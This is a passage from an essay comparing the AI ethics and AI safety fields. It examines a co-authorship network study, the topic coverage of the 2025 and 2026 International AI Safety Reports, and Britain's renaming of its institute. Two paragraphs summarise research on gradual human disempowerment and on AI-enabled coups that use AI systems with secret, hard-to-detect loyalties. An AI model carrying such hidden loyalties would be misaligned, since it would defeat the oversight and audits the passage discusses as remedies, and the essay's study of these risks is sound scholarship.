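But critics who say a field does too much of one thing aren't saying it does nothing else. People who want to reform a field have a reason to stress its faults, and Hagendorff concedes that claims about AI ethics as a whole are rather sweeping. Much of the criticism is also aimed at guidelines or engineers, and most of it dates from 2019 to 2022, before several of the studies of workers and surveillance described above. Not all ethicists find the field narrow, either. *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, a handbook chapter, calls it "sprawling" and asks what its proper scope should be.

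Critics inside the field also describe a different kind of narrowness from the one in the alleged caricature. They complain about a preoccupation with fairness, privacy, accountability and explainable decisions. They barely mention offensive chatbots, and accountability is one of the subjects that safety writers are accused of ignoring. Their criticism could support the claim that ethics scholars overvalue technical fixes, but not the claim that these scholars spend their time on rude language.

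Ethics scholars can make the opposite argument. Selbst and colleagues presented their paper at the field's leading conference, and Hagendorff and Munn published in journals on AI and philosophy. Their criticism of metrics is itself AI ethics, so the field can't consist only of metrics. This argument is logically correct, and it refutes any description that says "only" or "nothing but."

Complaints from inside AI ethics that the field is narrow don't rebut a claim about how much of its work goes to each topic. An essay on the neglect of data labelers adds one item to the literature, but it doesn't show what labelers earn or what contracts they sign. If every such complaint counted as proof of breadth, nobody could show that a field was narrow. Ethics scholars would do better to cite research that does what the critics wanted, such as the studies of moderators' contracts and Uber drivers' pay.

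Safety writers who quote these insiders should also note that the insiders want more research on power and social structure, and that some of them would say catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. Hagendorff (2020) thinks guidelines can justifiably ignore artificial general intelligence, which the paper calls "purely speculative," but not the hidden social and environmental costs of AI. Tafani (2022), in *What’s wrong with “AI ethics” narratives*, contrasts the "science fiction of AGI ethics" with the "reality of structural injustice."

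Hagendorff's claim that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI absurd is harder to defend now that Hinton, among others, has warned that digital intelligence could replace humans. The paper was also wrong to say that the guidelines didn't discuss the subject, because OpenAI's charter is entirely about artificial general intelligence. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarizes a 2018 review that covered 27 sets of principles and included general intelligence and superintelligence among its ten themes. Hagendorff did allow that guidelines might discuss whether to prohibit some research on general intelligence, since many people in AI took the danger seriously. A safety writer can fairly accept these scholars' account of what their field neglects and reject their view of catastrophic risk, but can't claim their support on both.

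## Whether safety research draws on ethics research

The charge of caricature often comes with a suspicion that safety researchers ignore ethics research altogether. "Ignore" could mean that they don't write papers with ethics researchers, don't cover the same subjects, or cover them without crediting earlier work. A safety researcher can do one of these without the others, and might, for example, read FAccT papers every week without ever meeting the people who wrote them.

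### Who writes papers together

The main evidence on collaboration is the co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller. They began with 102,329 papers from FAccT, AIES, a conference on secure machine learning and nine general venues for AI and language research. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, leaving 6,442 papers.

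Each paper has a score, *s* / (*s* + *e*), where *s* is the number of safety keywords it matches and *e* is the number of ethics keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Each author also gets a score, calculated the same way from all their papers together.

The main result is about homophily, measured as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same camp. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1%. Of the ties that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

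Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics." That can't be right, because an author who has published only on safety can't have written a paper with one who has published only on ethics. The joint paper would appear in both their records. If the count included only such authors, homophily would be 100% by definition.

The three percentages are consistent if every author, mixed or not, is counted in the camp they lean toward. If *a* is the number of ties between two safety authors, *b* the number between two ethics authors and *c* the number that cross, then *a* / (*a* + *c*) is 0.735 and *b* / (*b* + *c*) is 0.682. For every 100 ties that cross, there are therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share that stays within a camp is 491 / 591, or 83.1%, so about one tie in six crosses. If people had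 chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the ties would have crossed.

The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. Suppose five people write two papers together about jailbreaking and no other papers. All five are labeled safety researchers because of those papers, and the ten ties among them count as evidence that safety researchers work mostly with each other. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random among the authors. Shuffling removes the automatic match between co-authors' labels, so almost any real network would look more divided than the shuffled one. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on the papers each wrote without the other.

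The data may also understate the gap. FAccT and AIES supplied only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so at least 54% of the pure ethics papers came from other conferences. Many of the "ethics researchers" in the network are probably engineers who work on biased or hateful text. When one of them writes a paper with a jailbreaking specialist, it counts as a tie between the camps, but it doesn't connect AI safety to the sociologists and lawyers who study warehouses or welfare agencies.

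### What the keywords include

Roytburg and Miller, two computer scientists, compiled the ethics keywords from surveys of the field. The keywords include "labor rights," "worker surveillance," "facial recognition," "power asymmetry," "environmental justice" and "algorithmic accountability." They cover all five topics that safety writers allegedly leave out, which suggests that these topics are easy to find in the AI ethics literature.

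The list does lack terms for data labeling, carbon emissions and water, so a study of data center cooling might be included only if it also mentioned something like governance. Some of the sorting is also debatable. "Explainability" and "human feedback" are safety keywords, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety research.

In a trial on 225 papers, keywords alone caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also let through many that didn't belong, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. To check the model, two people judged 120 of its decisions and agreed on 111. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is just 111 divided by 120. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the true value must be lower.

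### Mixed authors and short paths

The same tables suggest that many authors publish in both fields. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but just over half of the authors with two or more papers had mixed records. If mixed papers were spread evenly, an author would need about seven papers to have an even chance of appearing on one, and most of these authors probably have far fewer. Many of them must therefore have written at least one paper in each field.

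Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate pairs of researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, researchers who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

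Within three steps, pairs of researchers from different camps are the least connected. Within five steps, though, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller see confirmation of a schism in the fact that only 16.9% of cross-camp pairs are connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the camp labels were shuffled. But much of the apparent distance between the fields comes from ethics researchers being poorly connected to one another, perhaps because they work in smaller teams.

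They also conclude that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they repeated the count with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, and again in networks where the ties were random but each author kept the same number of them.

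| Share of paths through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 58.0% figure for the top 1%, about 46 people, falls only to 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Any two arbitrary groups of AI researchers would therefore depend on the same few prolific co-authors almost as heavily, and only about five percentage points are related to safety and ethics.

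Roytburg and Miller's figures don't support their further claim that these connections collapse much faster than in the comparison networks when the best-connected authors are removed. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% had fallen by 37 points in the actual network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with randomized ties. The abstract also attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but the table is about authors. The published version (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) keeps these claims but links to the code and data, so other researchers can redo the analysis.

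The study shows that the two groups mostly write papers among themselves, which is also true of most specialties. It doesn't measure whether they read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but decided against it because they thought co-authorship was a clearer sign of full engagement. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas. They also left out preprints and web forums, where much safety research first appears.

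### What the international safety reports cover

In their conclusion, Roytburg and Miller extend the argument to policy, writing that the major international reports on AI safety focus on keeping AI under control and preventing human extinction, and largely neglect bias and fairness. Their only example is the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has become a prominent voice on catastrophic risk. Ninety-six experts contributed, including nominees of 30 countries.

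Anyone can check the remark against the table of contents. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, after Roytburg and Miller first published their study. The page counts below are approximate.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 pages | No section |
| Jobs and wages | 9 pages | 5 pages |
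| Market concentration | 5 pages | No section |
| Environment | 11 pages | No section |
| Privacy | 5 pages | No section |
| Loss of control, for comparison | 10 pages | 8 pages |

The remark is wrong about the 2025 edition. Bias gets nearly as much space as loss of control, and the environment gets more than any other risk. The first five subjects in the table take up 38 of the 87 pages on specific risks.

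The section on bias covers much more than metrics, including race, gender, age, disability, political opinion, and people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. For example, a system meant to help expectant mothers in rural Malawi will fail if developers train it on data from mothers in urban Canada. The section warns that companies' attempts to correct bias can introduce new kinds, for instance when the people who rate a model's answers are too similar. It also identifies a gap in ethics research: FAccT studies in 2023 were twice as likely to address race and gender as age.

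Ethics scholars could still object to where the section appears. The report classifies bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers and loss of control, and defines it as a systematic error. The bank in the earlier example would not fit that definition well. Its original system had equal error rates, so nothing had malfunctioned, and the unfairness, if there was any, was in wages and loan terms. The report's discussion is broader than its classification, though, because it also names existing social inequality as a source of bias.

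Data workers appear in a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The section describes "ghost work," the mostly hidden labor of collecting, cleaning and labeling data. Bengio and the other contributors say this work can provide opportunities but also brings erratic schedules, heavy workloads, little job security and exposure to graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The passage is only a paragraph long but includes most of what the studies of moderators and annotators found.

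The section on market concentration covers corporate power, but treats it partly as an engineering problem. Three companies control 67% of cloud computing, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few firms will probably make most of the important decisions about AI. The report warns that these firms or governments could use AI for manipulation and censorship. It gives equal attention to the danger that one flaw in a widely used model could disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. A scholar at the AI Now Institute would probably want more on who gains from this concentration.

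The 2025 edition estimates that AI causes between 0.1% and 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and it explains why this small share may grow. The energy chips use per calculation has been falling by about 26% a year, but the computing power used for training has been increasing fourfold a year. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Meta estimated that training its Llama 3 models emitted 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 40 times the estimate that made Strubell's 2019 paper famous.

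Neither edition has a separate section on surveillance or accountability. One reason is that both cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. Face recognition, hiring scores and policing software mostly do only one task each. The limit is reasonable for a report on the newest systems, but it excludes much of what ethics scholars study, even if the writers are willing to include it.

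### Why the second edition is narrower

The 2026 edition drops most of these subjects, which brings it much closer to what Roytburg and Miller described. Bengio and colleagues write that, after consultation, they chose to focus on "emerging risks," those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they say that the scope is narrower than before and list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects the first edition covered.

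The remaining material on labor is mainly about jobs. The executive summary reports no effect on overall employment so far but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. A new section on human autonomy covers whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of critical thinking and whether AI companions make some users lonelier. In a foreword, India's technology minister lists concentration of power among the subjects reviewed, but that subject no longer has its own section.

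Bengio and colleagues expect others, including a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, to cover the broader concerns. The panel has produced a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, dated July 1, 2026, which is listed in the notes to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

This division of labor isn't a caricature, because the footnote states what is missing and nobody could conclude that the writers deny environmental harm exists. But a minister who reads only one report on AI safety in 2026 will learn about biological weapons and job losses and find no section on discrimination or electricity. The narrowing is also relevant to the old dispute over the word "safety." The official 2025 safety report applied the word to nearly everything ethics scholars worry about, but the 2026 report in the same series did not.

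### A textbook, and two papers about power

The machine ethics chapter of Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has a section on fairness that explains several fairness metrics and why a system often can't satisfy all of them, as in the loan example. None of the book's eight chapters is devoted to labor, surveillance or the environment. But the opening chapter, on catastrophic risks, discusses the danger that governments or companies could use AI to entrench their power, including through mass surveillance, and the governance chapter discusses how societies should distribute the benefits of AI and the power it brings.

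The textbook thus teaches metrics from AI ethics and a theory of power from AI safety. It has much less on the studies of particular employers, police departments and welfare agencies. A student who assumed from the word "ethics" in the title that the book represents AI ethics would probably overestimate how much of that field is moral theory and measurement.

Other safety researchers have made power their main subject. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and two colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies respond to people's wishes partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, that need disappears, and institutions may gradually stop serving human interests even though each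 step looks sensible to the people taking it.

Three months later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, about a faster route. Leaders have always needed people such as soldiers and officials to carry out a coup, and those people can refuse, but an AI workforce might not. The paper describes systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Its remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, transparency about what models can do, and sharing access among several institutions.

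These papers address corporate and political power directly, so it is no longer plausible that safety researchers as a group overlook the subject. Kalluri asked how AI is already shifting power away from the people it describes, whereas the safety papers are mostly about a future in which AI can replace people. Ethics research has found that workers can lose power long before that. For example, Uber still needed its drivers when dynamic pricing made their pay harder to predict. A theory in which people have influence because institutions need their labor should account for such cases.

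The proposed audits also raise a problem that ethics scholars have worked on for years. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs access to the company that may have put it there. The recommendations by Raji, Xu and their colleagues on auditors' access and independence would apply to audits meant to prevent coups as well as to audits of hiring software.

### Whose research the 2025 report cites

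A safety text can discuss labor or bias and still treat the subject as if nobody had studied it before. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* does not. Its reference list includes many works by ethics scholars:

- **Bias:** Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to *Gender Shades*, and Safiya Noble's book on racism in search engines
- **Data work:** *Ghost Work*, the book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri that gave the report its term, and a study by Milagros Miceli and colleagues of how data workers' tasks are documented
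- **Environment:** the 2024 FAccT study by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell
- **Corporate power:** a paper on "open" AI and big technology companies whose authors include Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, both of whom have helped lead the AI Now Institute
- **Audits:** *Outsider Oversight*, and another paper by Raji and Buolamwini with Sasha Costanza-Chock
- **Documentation:** Bender's work with Batya Friedman on describing the data behind language systems

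The list also includes Lazar and Nelson's essay from *Science*, which criticized the prevailing approach to AI safety.

A reference list can't show how carefully anyone read the works on it, but the report uses some of these works more substantially than others. It uses measurements by Luccioni and her colleagues to support one of its main findings on energy, that everyday use of AI takes more energy than training does. It also cites "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" for roughly the point in the title, that consulting affected communities may not settle their conflicts. But it cites Noble's book, a long argument about race and commercial search, only to support the claim that experts from different disciplines should work together to control bias. It cites Lazar and Nelson when remarking that values conflict in diverse societies, rather than when discussing their case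 for sociotechnical research.

The 2025 report also cites some of the people who worked on it. The writing group included Raji, Strubell and Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in poorer countries and whose research appears in the passage on ghost work. Nelson was a senior adviser. The report's breadth is therefore good evidence of what happens when ethics researchers take part, but weaker evidence of what safety researchers would have read without them.

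The change in membership a year later supports the same conclusion. Raji, Strubell and Okolo were not in the writing group for 2026, when bias and the environment no longer had their own sections. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had joined, as had Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. Ethics researchers were still involved, with Kasirzadeh now a writer and Nelson still an adviser. It is unclear whether the new scope determined who was invited or the other way around.

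### How a researcher could miss the literature

The international reports drew on a lot of expert time, while an individual safety researcher has only the reading that colleagues recommend. Ahmed and her colleagues offer an account of where those recommendations come from. They argue that AI safety is an "epistemic community," a group of people who share moral convictions and a view of what counts as knowledge. The forums, career advice, forecasts and prize contests mentioned earlier both recruit new members and produce the ideas those members go on to study.

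In such a community, a student could read introductory posts, get advice on which problems matter most, win an essay prize and start a research job without coming across a FAccT paper. This could happen even if nobody looked down on ethics research. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's practices, not its citations, so their study explains how safety researchers might come to overlook ethics research but can't show how many do. It is also an outsiders' account. Many other academic fields also train newcomers on their own classics.

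Roytburg and Miller suggest another reason, which they call the scoping argument. An engineer may not know what to change in a model to meet a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity". This objection is somewhat persuasive when applied to general principles, and Munn made a similar one from within AI ethics. It is much less persuasive when applied to research that already provides a procedure, such as the five-stage audit by Raji and her colleagues, or measurements, such as energy per prompt.

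Roytburg and Miller also describe how the two fields could cooperate more closely. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings could make audits for discrimination more thorough. Ethics researchers' experience of designing systems with the people those systems affect could help answer whose values a model should follow, a question alignment research often leaves open. A single test could check both whether a model resists jailbreaking and whether it treats different groups fairly, so developers would have to face any conflict between the two.

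### Britain takes bias off the list

The British government made the clearest official decision to separate the two agendas. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the institute planned to evaluate effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A year later the institute was offering grants for "systemic" safety, and the 2025 international report used the institute's definition of the term, which includes the broader social risks of using AI.

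In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Weeks earlier, Kyle had co-signed a foreword praising the international report, which included eight pages on bias. The institute helped run the secretariat for both editions of the report, and is listed under its old name in the first and its new name in the second.

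Ministers made this decision, so it is weak evidence of what safety researchers think of ethics research. The government could also argue that Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, and that a small technical institute should do what they can't. But the announcement named bias and freedom of speech together, which treated discrimination as a dispute about what people may say. This is close to the caricature that ethics scholars complain about. A biased hiring program that rejects qualified applicants, for example, raises no question of free speech. The new remit also did not separate future dangers from present ones, because criminals were already using AI to commit fraud and make images of child abuse.
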